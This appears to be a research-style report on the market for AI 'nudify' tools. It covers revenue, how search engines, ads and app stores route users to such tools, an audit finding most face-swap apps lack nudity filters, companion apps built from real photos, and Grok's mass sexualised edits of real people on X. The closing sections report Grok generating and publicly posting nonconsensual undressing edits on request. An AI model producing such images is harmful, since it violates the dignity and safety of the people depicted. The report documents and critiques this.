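On 14 July 2025, Lakatos and Mantzarlis published what they believed to be the first estimate of nudify websites' turnover, which was up to $36 million a year. They reviewed the 85 sites in their study by hand to learn how each one charged and promoted itself, and combined this with data from several outside platforms. They did not have any site's accounts, and $36 million is the top of the range they thought likely.

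Earning $36 million a year, or $3 million a month, would take roughly 150,000 to 300,000 paying customers at the subscription prices ISD found. ISD counted about 40 million monthly visitors to its longer list of sites, so fewer than one visitor in a hundred would need to subscribe. The two samples come from different years and don't match, so this shows only that the revenue estimate is plausible. We also can't use the estimate to work out how many images people made, because subscribers may leave credits unused and other people make images without paying.

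The estimate covers only websites, not Telegram bots or phone apps, and it may be out of date. Ten of the top sites that Indicator tracked had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, while the ten most visited had more than 38 million in October 2026. The two lists may contain different sites, and the figures count visits rather than purchases, but the trade is unlikely to have shrunk.

Some of the revenue may come from scams. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* (2026) reports that some ads appeared to lead to services that never delivered the promised pictures. Cheated customers are unlikely to complain to the police. The possibility of scams is also a reason for caution about the features that sites advertise.

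Nudify sites' profits are smaller than their turnover because affiliates, payment intermediaries, hosting companies and some much larger businesses take a share. Indicator found that one popular nudify site was paying X for a blue badge, and that Meta had sold thousands of advertisements for such tools.

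## How search engines, adverts and app stores lead people to the tools

Operators pay X and Meta for promotion, but adverts bring only a small share of the traffic to the largest nudify websites. ISD listed 181 sites with roughly 40 million monthly visitors in total, of which the most popular site drew over 9 million. ISD used Similarweb's estimates to break down 161 million visits to the ten busiest sites between December 2025 and February 2026 by how people arrived.

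| How visitors arrived | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 84.5 million | 52.5% |
| From unpaid search results | 40.3 million | 25.0% |
| From links on other websites | 26.0 million | 16.1% |
| From social media | 5.8 million | 3.6% |
| From display adverts | 4.4 million | 2.7% |

A visit counts as direct when someone types the address, uses a bookmark or opens a link from outside the browser, such as one in a messaging app. The table counts visits, not people, so it gives regular customers a lot of weight. Someone who finds a site through Google and then returns twenty times by bookmark adds one search visit and twenty direct visits. Excluding direct visits, search accounts for 53% of visits and links on other websites for 34%. Those shares are probably a better guide to how newcomers arrive, although some must also come directly, through a link from a friend.

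### Search results and lists of recommended tools

ISD's researchers entered simple terms for these apps into Google, Bing and Yahoo, the three most used search engines in the United Kingdom. All three returned links to nudify tools on the first page.

The top search results included articles recommending particular apps or Telegram bots. Some came from niche outlets about technology, pornography or deepfakes, and others from unrelated websites, including one about crochet. One high-ranking list of Telegram bots appeared in an online publication about affiliate marketing, which makes sense given the commissions nudify sites pay. Publishers often update these lists as Telegram removes bots.

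A ranked list with links means novices don't have to find the right tool themselves, which participants in Mehta and colleagues' pilot had found the hardest part. These lists are on separate websites, so a search company could remove every nudify site from its results and still lead people to the tools.

ISD also asked six chatbots for a list of nudify apps, and all six refused. Two of them, Gemini and Copilot, belong to Google and Microsoft, whose search engines had returned such lists. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a search engine links to pages other people wrote, and worried parents and journalists use the same search terms. A few refusals are also limited evidence. Still, both companies have software that can recognise the request, so they could at least rank the promotional lists lower.

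### Promotion on social media

YouTube sent the ten sites 1.82 million visits in the three months, more than any other social network. X sent 1.3 million, Reddit 691,000, Facebook 464,000 and Instagram 391,000. TikTok sent fewer than 4,000, although some users there promote tools in return for free credits.

ISD easily found YouTube videos promoting particular nudify apps, some with discount codes. YouTube prohibits content that directs viewers to sexually explicit sites. Its lead over the other networks may exist because people can keep finding a video through search long after a post on X has disappeared from view.

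Promotion on X looked more organised. Between December 2025 and March 2026, ISD found 5,745 links to commercial nudify sites, 82% of them to two sites. One of the sites had at least five coordinated accounts, which published more than 1,131 promotional posts. Another operator ran three accounts, each aimed at a different gender or sexual orientation.

Promoters also posted in the replies to other people's photos. Between November 2025 and April 2026, 3,674 accounts posted links to a single tool more than 7,000 times, and many posted identical wording at the same time. They typically chose pictures of women in bikinis or partly undressed, so readers saw the advert beside a photo they could upload. In one case, ISD found the same messages under pictures of a visibly underage girl.

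Promotional posts with video averaged 891 likes, replies and other engagements, compared with 21 for text-only posts. The gap may not reflect real interest, because automated accounts can like and share each other's posts. ISD cites Graphika's finding that about 45,000 accounts, very probably automated, had promoted one nudify service on X since April 2025.

### Telegram as a shop and a backup

Telegram sent only about 248,000 visits to the ten websites, but many of its users do not need to visit a website. ISD found at least 36 bots that make the images inside Telegram, typically from about $1 each, with a few free attempts for new users. It also found public channels that distribute the results, two with around 74,000 members each, and others that only list tools and describe their features.

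Most of the links ISD collected from 148 Telegram bots, channels and groups led to open-source AI software and technology news, while a smaller set of promotional channels concentrated on commercial nudify sites. Someone who arrives for a quick image can therefore also come across the harder method of running a model at home. ISD could study only public material, so links shared in private groups may differ.

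Telegram's terms forbid illegal pornography in public channels and bots. In 2024, WIRED found that the company seemed to remove nudify bots only after journalists reported them, and that new ones soon took their place. Some operators plan for removal by including instructions in the bot's description, sometimes with links to a spare bot or the connected website.

The websites link to Telegram in turn. An automated scan found references to it on only 15 of the 181 sites, but a clear majority of the 28 that ISD checked by hand had a Telegram channel, bot or affiliate group. An operator with both a website and a Telegram presence can use either one to tell customers where the other has moved, and so loses fewer customers when a company removes one of them.

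### Adverts on Facebook and Instagram

Adverts reach people who were not looking for a nudify tool. Their 2.7% share of traffic to nudify websites understates their importance, because many adverts on Meta's platforms lead to phone apps, which ISD's figures leave out.

By June 2025, Indicator had identified more than 10,000 adverts for nudify tools on Meta's platforms. That month, Meta said in *Taking Action Against 'Nudify' Apps* (2025) that it removed such adverts and the accounts behind them, blocked links to the websites and hid the results for certain search terms. It also announced a lawsuit in Hong Kong against Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind a network of nudify apps. According to Indicator, the company had repeatedly got around Meta's advert review. Meta sued to stop the developer from advertising on its platforms, so even a complete victory would leave the apps on sale.

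A week later, Bellingcat's *Meta's Suit Against Hong Kong Firm Was Just the Beginning* (2025) linked more companies to the same network. Apple's and Google's store listings for one related app described it as a chat product offering emotional support, while adverts on social media offered nude images of real women.

The adverts continued after the lawsuit. Indicator and the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit that studies online disinformation, soon found thousands of new ones. ISD found that a series of pages with stock or AI-generated profile pictures had run a single advert more than 600 times in the United Kingdom between April and July 2025.

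In July 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a nonprofit that investigates technology companies, traced many of the adverts to GatherOne, a Beijing agency that is one of Meta's business partners. According to its report, *Meta’s Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads*, China blocks Facebook and Instagram, so Chinese companies that want to reach foreign customers on those platforms buy nearly all their adverts through eleven agencies that Meta has approved, including GatherOne. European Union law requires platforms to name who paid for an advert, so the investigators could search Meta's public advert database for GatherOne's name.

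The investigators found 210 Facebook pages that had run 30,800 adverts for face-swap and other AI apps. Together, 43 of these pages had run more than 7,600 adverts for apps that the investigators confirmed could undress women or put their faces into sexual images. These figures are minimums for the sample, because some of the other apps had already left the stores and some kept features behind a paywall. Meta had removed adverts from 179 of the pages for breaking its rules on sexual content, but at least two dozen kept advertising afterwards.

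The Tech Transparency Project suspects that Meta tolerates nudify adverts because they bring in revenue. Meta's revenue from China was $18.35 billion in 2024, and Reuters reported that, according to internal documents, about 19% of it came from adverts for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. That is good evidence of a motive, but it doesn't prove that anyone at Meta decided to let nudify adverts through. Meta said that it takes "aggressive steps" against the apps and penalises advertisers who break its rules. After the investigation, GatherOne stopped accepting new advertising accounts for AI nudify, face-swap and girlfriend services.

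Indicator counted again in September 2026 and found at least 11,336 adverts for nudify websites since February. Together they reached millions of users. Meta had removed 85.7% of them, but we usually can't tell how long an advert ran before it was removed. More than half, 5,909, promoted web addresses or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta. Meta could have checked new adverts against a list it already had, so new tactics can't fully explain why these ran. Meta blamed criminals who adapt to its moderation and said it would review the adverts.

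These counts don't give a failure rate, since nobody outside Meta knows how many nudify adverts it rejected before they ran. Ars Technica's *This is the AI men actually use* (2026) reports that the Tech Transparency Project counted 332 adverts that year containing child sexual abuse material that Meta had failed to detect. The vast majority promoted AI apps made in China.

### Searching the Apple and Google stores

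An app store makes a tool look respectable. Apple tells developers that experts review every app, and a customer can pay with the card already on file. In two investigations published in January and April 2026, the Tech Transparency Project tested how easily a person could find undressing apps in app stores.

For its January investigation, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, the Tech Transparency Project searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress". It tested dozens of the top results, along with apps from a list that the broadcaster CNBC had shared, using AI-generated pictures of fictional women. It asked image and video generators to make a clothed woman appear nude or partly nude, and tried to put her face on a nude body with face-swap apps.

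They counted 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Because 38 were in both, there were 64 different apps. The organisation later used a figure of "more than 100", which counts those 38 twice.

For its April investigation, *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, the Tech Transparency Project searched both app stores for seven terms, using new accounts with no history. Some terms were explicit, and others, such as "face swap", were ones anybody might search for. It tested the first ten apps for each term, including sponsored ones. Apple's store returned 46 different apps, of which 18 (39%) could undress women. Google's returned 49, of which 20 (41%) could.

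The test was too broad in one way and too narrow in another. It covered apps that could show a woman nude or "scantily clad", so some of the apps counted may not produce nudity but will put her in a bikini. The researchers also counted some apps based on the templates on display, without running them. But they used only free features, so they would have missed an undressing function that only subscribers could use and that the home screen didn't advertise. They left out Grok, which came up first in several searches, because the app blocked their attempts.

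The researchers also recorded the autocomplete suggestions that appeared after each keystroke. Apple's store suggested nothing for "nudify", but its suggestions for the other terms led to nine nudify apps. Suggestions in Google's store led to two. Someone with only a vague idea of what to look for can learn the search terms this way.

Both companies also showed adverts beside the results. In three of the Apple searches, the top result was an advert for an app that could undress women. Two of the Google searches produced a scrolling row of dozens of sponsored apps, many of them openly pornographic. One of the apps offered to remove the clothes from a photo of a real person. Apple and Google sold these placements but may not have chosen which adverts appeared for which searches, because advertisers bid for search terms. One developer responded by reviewing the keywords it advertised on.

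The April investigation also found 31 nudify apps rated suitable for minors. Google said that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings in its store. Both stores calculate ratings from information that developers submit, so a developer who honestly describes an app as a photo editor may get a low age rating. The new questions Apple introduced in November 2026 cover dating features and virtual companions that engage in sexual or romantic chat, which will require a rating of at least 18. They do not cover photo editing that undresses people.

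### What the download and revenue totals measure

The apps in the April investigation had 483 million downloads and $122 million in lifetime revenue, according to AppMagic, a company that analyses the app market. The January totals were 705 million and $117 million. The two lists overlap, so the totals can't be added together.

Neither total measures misuse, because AppMagic's figures cover each app as a whole, including its legitimate uses. One app in the January investigation had more than 10 million downloads, but it sells talking avatars, dance videos and lip-sync animation, and many of its users have probably never tried to undress anybody. Another app, which has ready-made templates for removing clothes, had just over 10,000 downloads. These are only two examples, but they suggest that dual-use apps account for most of the downloads. The April figures average about 25 cents of revenue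 per download, so most people who installed the apps probably paid nothing.

Apple and Google take a commission of up to 30% on purchases inside apps. Neither investigation specifies whether AppMagic's revenue figure is before or after that commission. The January report says the companies take a cut "of that revenue", which suggests the figure is before commission, but the wording is too loose to be sure.

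- If customers paid $122 million in total, the most that the stores could have earned is $36.6 million (30% of $122 million).
- If $122 million is what developers had left, customers paid about $174 million and the stores' maximum share is about $52 million.

The true commission is probably lower, since 30% is the top rate. At 15%, the two estimates would be about $18 million and $22 million. All four figures cover all use of the apps since launch, including harmless use. They exclude the stores' advertising revenue, which outsiders cannot estimate from these data.

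These amounts are tiny for companies of this size, so the commission seems a weak explanation for why the apps stayed. It may matter more that a very large store is hard to police. Apple says that in one year it stopped more than 150,000 apps with safety issues from reaching customers.

### The stores' rules and what they removed

Both stores already had rules against these apps. Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, as they stood in April 2026, banned overtly sexual or pornographic material and hidden features. They also required apps that host users' content to filter it, provide a way to report it and block abusive users. Google banned sexual nudity and apps that degrade or objectify people, such as those that "claim to undress people", even as a prank.

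The word "claim" covers a nudify app that advertises its purpose but not a dual-use app that doesn't, so a reviewer has to judge the dual-use app under the broader ban on objectifying people. The Tech Transparency Project treated an edit that put a woman in a bikini as a likely violation. A company that makes AI companions replied that swimwear is not sexual content, and the lawyer for a face-swap app said that Google had investigated it and found no breach. Both have an obvious interest in that reading, but Google's rule does leave the line unclear.

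After the January investigation, Apple said it had removed 28 of the apps (the investigators counted 27) and warned other developers. Google removed 31 within hours. After the April investigation, Apple removed 15 and Google seven, and Google said its enforcement was continuing. Neither company explained how the apps had passed review or what it did with the revenue. The European Commission has also questioned Apple, Google and Meta.

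Some developers changed their apps instead of losing them. Three apps that had made nude images in January no longer did so when the researchers retested them, although they would still put the woman in a bikini. Another developer, whose app was built on xAI's image model, said he had no idea it could produce such extreme content. He tightened the moderation settings and raised the age rating from 16 to 18. A single test before launch would probably have shown him the problem.

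ISD's searches suggest that the removals had some effect. In March 2026, common terms for nudify apps still returned numerous results in both stores, but in June the same terms returned none. The stores had acted against apps that people could find with those terms, but not all nudify apps had gone. One face-swap app with a "One-Click Undress" tool remained in Google's store until late July, and customers didn't need to search for it because adverts on Meta's platforms took them there.

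Apple changed its App Store rules on 16 October 2026, according to *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification and ‘bait-and-switch’* (Mendes, 2026) and Apple's developer news page, *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. Apple says that nudification apps were always prohibited as pornography, but the revised guideline 1.2 now names nonconsensual intimate imagery, including AI-generated imagery, as something that apps must proactively prevent and remove. Developers without adequate safeguards risk removal from the store.

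The other relevant change, guideline 2.5.19, concerns developers who show reviewers a harmless app and add harmful functions after approval. Apple can now expel them from its developer programme under a specific rule, though the older ban on hidden features already allowed this in serious cases. The new rule suits an app that poses as a chat companion, but guideline 1.2 is likely to matter more for the photo editors and face-swap apps in the 2026 investigations, because many of them did not need to hide their functions. The investigators undressed their test figures with ordinary, free features, and Apple's reviewers could have done the same unless those features were added after approval.

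## Face-swap and photo-editing apps sold as entertainment

Developers market most face-swap apps as harmless fun, such as putting a friend into a film scene or trying on a celebrity's face. The same function will put a colleague's face on a naked body unless the developer prevents it.

Developers of face-swap and photo-editing apps sold as entertainment can prevent misuse more easily than someone running a nude-image site for consenting adults, who would have to verify everyone's consent. App developers can refuse all nude pictures and lose almost none of their intended customers. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) tested how many developers do this.

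### How the researchers tested the apps

The researchers searched Apple's and Google's stores for "face swap", ignored the sponsored results and kept 420 listings, half from each store. An app listed in both stores can count twice. To qualify for the test, an app had to accept two pictures of the user's choice, one for the face and one for the body. They excluded 265 listings.

| Reason for exclusion | Listings |
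|---|---|
| No face-swap function | 82 |
| Swaps faces only into the developer's own pictures (templates) | 50 |
| Listing had disappeared by the time of the test | 43 |
| App crashed, would not open or was unusable because of adverts | 38 |
| Swaps faces only in video | 21 |
| Other, such as not in English or too old for the test phone | 19 |
| Swaps faces only in live camera footage | 10 |
| Swaps faces only between people in one group photo | 2 |

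Exclusion says nothing about safety. Of the excluded apps, 83 did swap faces, but in a way that didn't fit the test.

The researchers tested the other 155 as an ordinary user would, using only the normal interface and no technical skill. They tried to swap a clothed person's face onto a nude body, using four pairs of pictures, one each for a light-skinned man, a light-skinned woman, a dark-skinned man and a dark-skinned woman. They varied sex and skin tone because earlier studies had found that nudity detectors work better on some bodies than on others.

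All eight pictures were AI-generated. The researchers considered paying models or sex workers for real ones, but an app's developer might have kept and reused the pictures, and people short of money might have agreed against their better judgement. The researchers acknowledge that generated nudes raise an ethical problem too, because the AI models that make them probably learned from pictures scraped from the web without permission. They ran reverse image searches to check that the pictures didn't show a recognisable person.

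The researchers rated an app unsafe if all four swaps worked, partly safe if some did, and safe if none did. When an app gave an unexplained error, they tried again with clothed pictures. If that worked, they assumed the app had blocked the nude picture, which gave developers the benefit of the doubt.

### Seven in ten apps had no working filter

| Result | iPhone apps | Android apps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
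| Unsafe | 68 (80.0%) | 41 (58.6%) | 109 (70.3%) |
| Partly safe | 7 (8.2%) | 9 (12.9%) | 16 (10.3%) |
| Safe | 10 (11.8%) | 20 (28.6%) | 30 (19.4%) |
| All tested | 85 | 70 | 155 |

Some of the unsafe apps warned users not to upload explicit material and then made the swap anyway. One iPhone app blurred the genitals, but the researchers still counted it as unsafe because the picture showed a mostly nude body.

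The difference between the stores is statistically significant (p = 0.012), meaning that a gap this large would appear by chance about once in 80 samples if apps in both stores were equally safe. Daffalla and colleagues suggest that Google's rules may explain the difference, because Google requires apps with generative AI to block prohibited content and Apple had no such specific rule. This is plausible, but 41 of the Android apps got into Google's store despite the rule. Apple revised its guidelines five months after the audit, so repeating the test could show whether the changes have made a difference.

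Of the 16 partly safe apps, eight failed only on pictures of darker-skinned people, three failed only on pictures of lighter-skinned people, and five failed on both. Across all 16 apps, the filters missed 15 pictures of darker-skinned people and 10 of lighter-skinned people. If the pattern is real, the same filter protects some people less than others because of their skin colour. The evidence is thin because there was only one pair of pictures for each combination of sex and skin tone, so a pose or the lighting might explain a failure. Two of the eight apps that failed only on darker-skinned people also appear to be the iPhone and Android versions of one product, the most popular in the sample.

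### Signals that did not predict safety

Daffalla and colleagues looked for a way to identify unsafe apps from information app stores already have, but did not find one.

The researchers thought popular apps might be safer because stores look at them more closely, or less safe because some customers want an unfiltered app. On Android, the number of installs made no detectable difference. Apple doesn't publish installs, so for iPhones they used the number of ratings. That result also fell short of significance, but only narrowly (p was about 0.06), and the analysis covered only 65 of the 85 apps, so a weak relationship on iPhones is still possible.

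None of the 155 app store descriptions mentioned undressing people or making nude pictures, and two didn't mention face swapping. A store that searched descriptions for suspicious words would have missed all 109 unsafe apps.

The researchers found terms of service for only 106 of the 155 apps, and the terms made no measurable difference to what an app would produce. Of the 52 apps whose terms banned obscene or sexually explicit material, 36 (69%) were unsafe, almost the same share as among all the apps. Of the 38 that required users to have the consent of the people in their pictures, 27 (71%) were unsafe.

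Of the 98 apps whose privacy policies covered face data, 81 processed it on a server and 17 on the user's phone. Neither group was significantly safer. The researchers had expected developers to process faces on the phone, which might limit the developers' liability.

Google's Gemini model labelled most of the terms and policies, and its labels agreed well with the researchers' own on samples they checked by hand. A bigger limitation is that the safe group had only 30 apps, so the tests could easily have missed a modest relationship. Even so, it's hard to see how a store could rely on such a weak signal, and testing the apps directly cost the researchers only $1,057 in subscriptions, or about $7 per app, plus their time.

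### Marketing that encourages using other people's faces

Although no app description mentioned nudity, many encouraged users to upload pictures of other people. Sixty-three of the 155 apps (41%) suggested swapping faces with celebrities, and 45 (29%) suggested friends, family or other people the user knows. One description read, "Swap faces with friends, family, or even your favorite celebrities."

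Most of these apps also encouraged users to share the results, including 52 of the 63 that mentioned celebrities and 38 of the 45 that mentioned friends or family. These apps therefore prompt users to distribute what they make, which was once a separate step for an abuser.

The apps present using somebody's face without asking as normal, and only a quarter of them have a rule about consent in their terms, though most people probably wouldn't mind a friend putting them in a film scene as a joke. Apps that mentioned celebrities were unsafe somewhat more often than the rest (79% against 64%), but the researchers found no significant link between an app's advertised uses and its safety. They did not study whether the marketing leads to abuse.

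The screens inside an app can differ from its store page. One app's tutorial told users to put their face "wherever your imagination dares", added "we won't judge" with a winking emoji, and promised that all processing took place on the device. The researchers came across only a few screens like this and didn't count them, so such screens may be unusual.

Many apps supply templates, which are ready-made pictures or videos into which the user puts a face. The researchers excluded 50 apps because they accepted only templates. None of these apps offered nude templates, but 22 had sexually suggestive ones, with labels such as "hot girls" and "bikini". The Tech Transparency Project found at least 30 templates of women in lingerie and other revealing outfits in one app.

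Templates give users less control than letting them choose any body, but they make the developer more responsible. When a user uploads a nude picture, the developer can say that the user chose it. With a template, the developer has already chosen the body, clothes and pose, and the user adds only a face. The preview also doesn't always show how the finished video will end. One photo app advertised filters for anime characters and cartoons, but the first template on its home page was a video of a woman ripping off her dress. When the Tech Transparency Project tried it on an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman, the video showed her bare chest.

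In the audit, 106 apps (68%) advertised other functions alongside face swapping. Seventy had filters and effects, some of which can make a swap look more realistic, 27 could animate a still picture, 12 could change clothes and six could generate or alter voices. One offered to turn anybody's photo into a video of a kiss. A user of an unsafe app with these features could make a nude picture, animate it and possibly give it a voice without leaving the app. Daffalla and colleagues didn't test these combinations, and a safety filter on the animation tool might block some of them. In the basic test, 17 of the 27 apps with animation (63%) were unsafe, which was no worse than the other apps.

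Users had to pay before they could swap faces in 61 of the 109 unsafe apps (56%), 8 of the 16 partly safe ones (50%) and 9 of the 30 safe ones (30%). The paper's text gives somewhat lower figures in places. The average price was $5.47 for the unsafe apps and $5.30 for the safe ones, so apps without a filter weren't noticeably more expensive.

The gap between 56% and 30% is larger than chance would usually produce, but Daffalla and colleagues don't report a statistical test of it, and it may only reflect differences between the two stores. The swap was free in 48 of the unsafe apps.

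### Companions made from a photo

Companion apps let a user chat with an invented character, often one the developer advertises as an AI girlfriend or boyfriend. Many also let the user set the character's appearance by uploading a photo. Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, found 489 companion apps in the two stores in October 2025. That December, one of the researchers went through 30 of them screen by screen, as Gibson and colleagues had done with nudify sites. The sample was the ten apps with the most reviews, ten chosen at random from the rest of the top tenth, and ten at random from the remainder.

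Fourteen of the 30 apps could give a companion a real person's appearance from a photo. Nine let users directly control the companion's body, for example by dressing it in lingerie or making nude pictures. Five did both, and all five could produce photorealistic images. None of those five was among the ten most-reviewed apps. This suggests that the riskiest combination is less common among market leaders, although ten apps is a small group.

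These are counts of features, not of successful abuse. The researchers uploaded only screenshots of the apps' own interfaces, so they don't know whether a filter would have stopped a user from turning a colleague's photo into a nude. The Tech Transparency Project went a little further in April 2026. Its investigators made a companion from a photo of a woman in one app, which let them write her a backstory and offered "lover" as a personality. In another app, the companion refused to send a topless selfie but sent one in a bikini.

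Unlike a still image, a companion can reply. A user can make a copy of a former partner that flirts and agrees to requests the real woman would refuse, without her ever knowing that it exists. Strangers may also find the copy, because 16 of the 30 apps had feeds showing companions that other users had created. In one app's feed, the researchers saw a companion with the name and picture of a real social media influencer, and they could not tell whether the influencer had authorised it.

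Some developers have added safeguards for photos of real people. When the researchers tried to make a video of their companion in one popular app, the app displayed a message that the picture looked like a photo of a real person and offered to change its style. The picture was actually AI-generated. A false alarm like this is a minor inconvenience, but Brigham and colleagues point out that a restyled picture can still be recognisable.

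There is also some evidence that people use such services on women they know. Mashable's *'Spicy' AI chatbot and image generator left millions of photos exposed* (2025) describes an erotic chatbot platform that left nearly two million images and videos open to the public. The files included Snapchat screenshots of women who were not famous, at least one yearbook photo, and pictures from a face-swap feature that the platform had since dropped. The total covers all kinds of files, so it isn't a count of victims.

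### The developers' defences

Developers who answered the Tech Transparency Project's questions generally made one of four arguments. Few disputed what the investigators had made with their apps.

The lawyer for one face-swap company said that its templates, which included women in bikinis and Playboy covers, were "curated creative assets intended for entertainment and parody" and contained no nudity. The company also makes the most popular app in the audit, which blocked most of the nude test pictures, so its claim to keep nudity out has some support. But parody needs a target that the audience recognises. Putting a politician's face on a magazine cover might qualify, while putting a classmate's face on a woman in a bikini does not, and the software processes both faces the same way. The defence also doesn't cover pictures that users supply themselves.

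A second argument is that the user is responsible. The company behind the companion that sent the bikini picture said its filter had worked "exactly as designed" and that users bear sole responsibility for the content they seek to generate. Users are responsible for what they do, but that doesn't mean nobody else is, and the person in the photo never agreed to the terms that put the blame on the user. These apps also differ from a pencil or a camera, whose makers can't see what customers do with them. In most of the audited apps whose policies covered face data, the photo passes through a server that the developer runs or rents, where software could check it before making the swap.

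This argument is stronger legally in the United States than it is ethically. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from liability for what their users create. Daffalla and colleagues argue that an app could lose that protection if it has no safeguards and its design or marketing encourages abuse. They rely on a case in which Roommates.com, a site for finding flatmates, lost its immunity because it required users to state preferences that broke fair housing law. The analogy seems reasonable for an app with suggestive templates but weaker for a plain upload box, which doesn't require anyone to do anything unlawful.

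Other developers said their apps were never meant for this, including a San Francisco company that said its face-swap app was "not designed, marketed, or intended" to create nudity and called the investigators' result a "potential edge case or enforcement gap". Judging by store descriptions, the first claim is probably true of nearly every app in the audit. The second is hard to accept, because a nude picture is the most obvious thing someone would use to misuse a face-swap app, and seven in ten apps failed on all four attempts.

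The remaining defence is that the developer did not know about the misuse. A developer in Istanbul said the company was "not previously aware of this specific scenario" and had since added safeguards. The claim may well be sincere, since small developers often rent a model from another company and may test only the uses they have in mind. That would explain one failure, but not why a developer hadn't checked for such misuse after two years of news about nudify tools.

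A dress-up app with more than 10 million downloads, which Google's store rated as suitable for all ages, blurred a nude result and warned that it had detected adult content, but then let the user tap to see the picture. The developer, a company in Poland, therefore already had a nudity detector and only needed to make it block the image, so complete ignorance of the problem is an especially poor explanation in this case. A representative conceded that the app "should not behave in this way" and said the company had released a corrected Android version that same day, though the iPhone version would take longer.

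Such quick fixes count against the developers because they show that safeguards could have been added earlier. They also suggest that many developers don't depend on this use of their apps and will stop it when somebody complains. One company in Singapore said it had added OpenAI's moderation tool to check what users submit, and another check on the finished pictures. Its app was one of the three that had stopped making nude images when the Tech Transparency Project retested them. The company said it had classed bikini pictures as "fashion or lifestyle" and would now treat them more strictly.

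### Limits of the audit

The 70% figure refers to 109 unsafe apps out of the 155 that could swap one uploaded face onto one uploaded body. Those 109 apps make up 26% of all 420 listings, but that percentage underestimates the unsafe share because it counts every untested app as safe.

Daffalla and colleagues used only one search term, so they would have missed apps that describe the function in other words. The term may also have worked better in one store than in the other, which could explain part of the gap between iPhone and Android. They tested only still images, which excluded the 31 apps that swap faces only in video or live footage. The true number of unsafe apps is therefore probably higher than 109, but the percentage could be higher or lower.

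The choice of pictures also matters because some filters may treat AI-generated pictures differently from real photographs. All four bodies were fully nude and standing, so a "safe" app refused those four pictures but might still accept one of a woman in underwear. The stores also change quickly, and forty-three listings disappeared between the search and the test.

The most important gap is the lack of data on how many customers use the apps to make nude swaps. The researchers made every nude swap they counted, so they measured what the apps allow.

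The closest evidence is an unprotected database of 1,099,985 files from an AI image app that offered face swaps, described in *Popular AI Generator Exposed Over One Million Images* (Fowler, 2025). Nearly all the files in a limited sample were pornographic, some showed swapped faces on generated bodies, and some appeared to depict minors. Others seemed to be unaltered photos of real people, although the app's privacy policy said it would not save real users' faces to the cloud, which is a reason to be cautious about the promises in the 155 apps' policies. SAN's *Unsecure database exposes 1 million pornographic AI images, deepfakes* quotes the operator as saying that its "priority is the safety of users and the public".

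Fowler doesn't claim that the people pictured had refused consent, and the files couldn't have shown whether they had. The app was also openly for adults, and its store description warned of nudity, so its customers probably differ from those of an all-ages meme app. The best records of misuse of the meme apps are probably on the developers' own servers.

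## Grok's image editing on X

In early 2026, Grok posted its pictures publicly on X, so outsiders could see much of what people made with it, which they can't do with a face-swap app. Because several groups counted those pictures, researchers know more about actual misuse of Grok than about misuse of nudify sites or photo apps.

### The surge

xAI released Grok in 2023 and connected it to X in December 2024. Any user could then mention Grok's account in a thread and get an answer in the same place. Most people have used it to look things up, check facts and argue, according to research that Fontana and colleagues cite.

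Campaigners complained about Grok's images before xAI added image editing to X in late December 2025. In August 2025, fifteen groups called for an investigation of Grok Imagine, xAI's separate app for making pictures and videos. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), that app made it somewhat harder to use real photos.

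On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and a picture of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, counted Grok's images using data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts from X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with them, about 14 times as many.

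Musk's posts probably don't explain all of that rise. The editing feature was only days old, so part of the earlier period may predate it, and users were also copying one another. *Grok'd*, by the British nonprofit Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), covers 1,625 requests for abusive edits collected from a single hour on 7 January. More than half contained similar or repeated wording that served only to undress or degrade somebody. Each public request showed other users what Grok would accept, so a newcomer only had to paste it under another photo.

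Of those requests, 1,168 concerned women and 457 concerned men. Almost all the requests about women (98%) sexualised them, compared with 66% of those about men. Other requests about men were for pictures that mocked their weight or caricatured their ethnicity. CIR found the requests by searching for keywords, so its sample can't show what share of all requests were abusive.

### One public reply

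Grok made and published each edit in a single reply under the original photo. Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) summarises a complaint by the founder of MuslimGirl.com, who had posted a photo of herself in a fur coat and hijab. She alleges that several accounts replied with requests for sexual images and that Grok posted the results underneath, including pictures of her in lingerie and a version without the hijab. She also alleges that when she reported the images, X at first hid them from her but not from other users. Ten days later, police advised her to make her account private. These allegations are unproven.

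Removing a hijab may expose nothing that a nudity filter would recognise, but she says the edit targeted her religious identity. Making an account private is also a serious drawback for somebody who uses X to reach the public. In January, attorneys general from at least 30 US states and territories asked xAI for a different remedy, which was to let every X user control whether Grok could edit their content, according to the D.C. Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*.

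The public design may also have helped X's business. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, wrote on 6 January that a surge of traffic over four days had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. Bier did not mention the images, and the claim covers all of X, so we can't tell how much of the traffic came from them. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. The engagement figure alone can't confirm that suspicion.

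Conger and colleagues compare the surge with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people. At its peak in 2023, the forum hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, a collection that took a community of hobbyists years to build. Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a video takes more work than a still and some of the women in Grok's images may not exist.

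### The paywall and the block

On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. (Conger and colleagues give the date as 8 January, perhaps because of time zones.) The number of images fell significantly.

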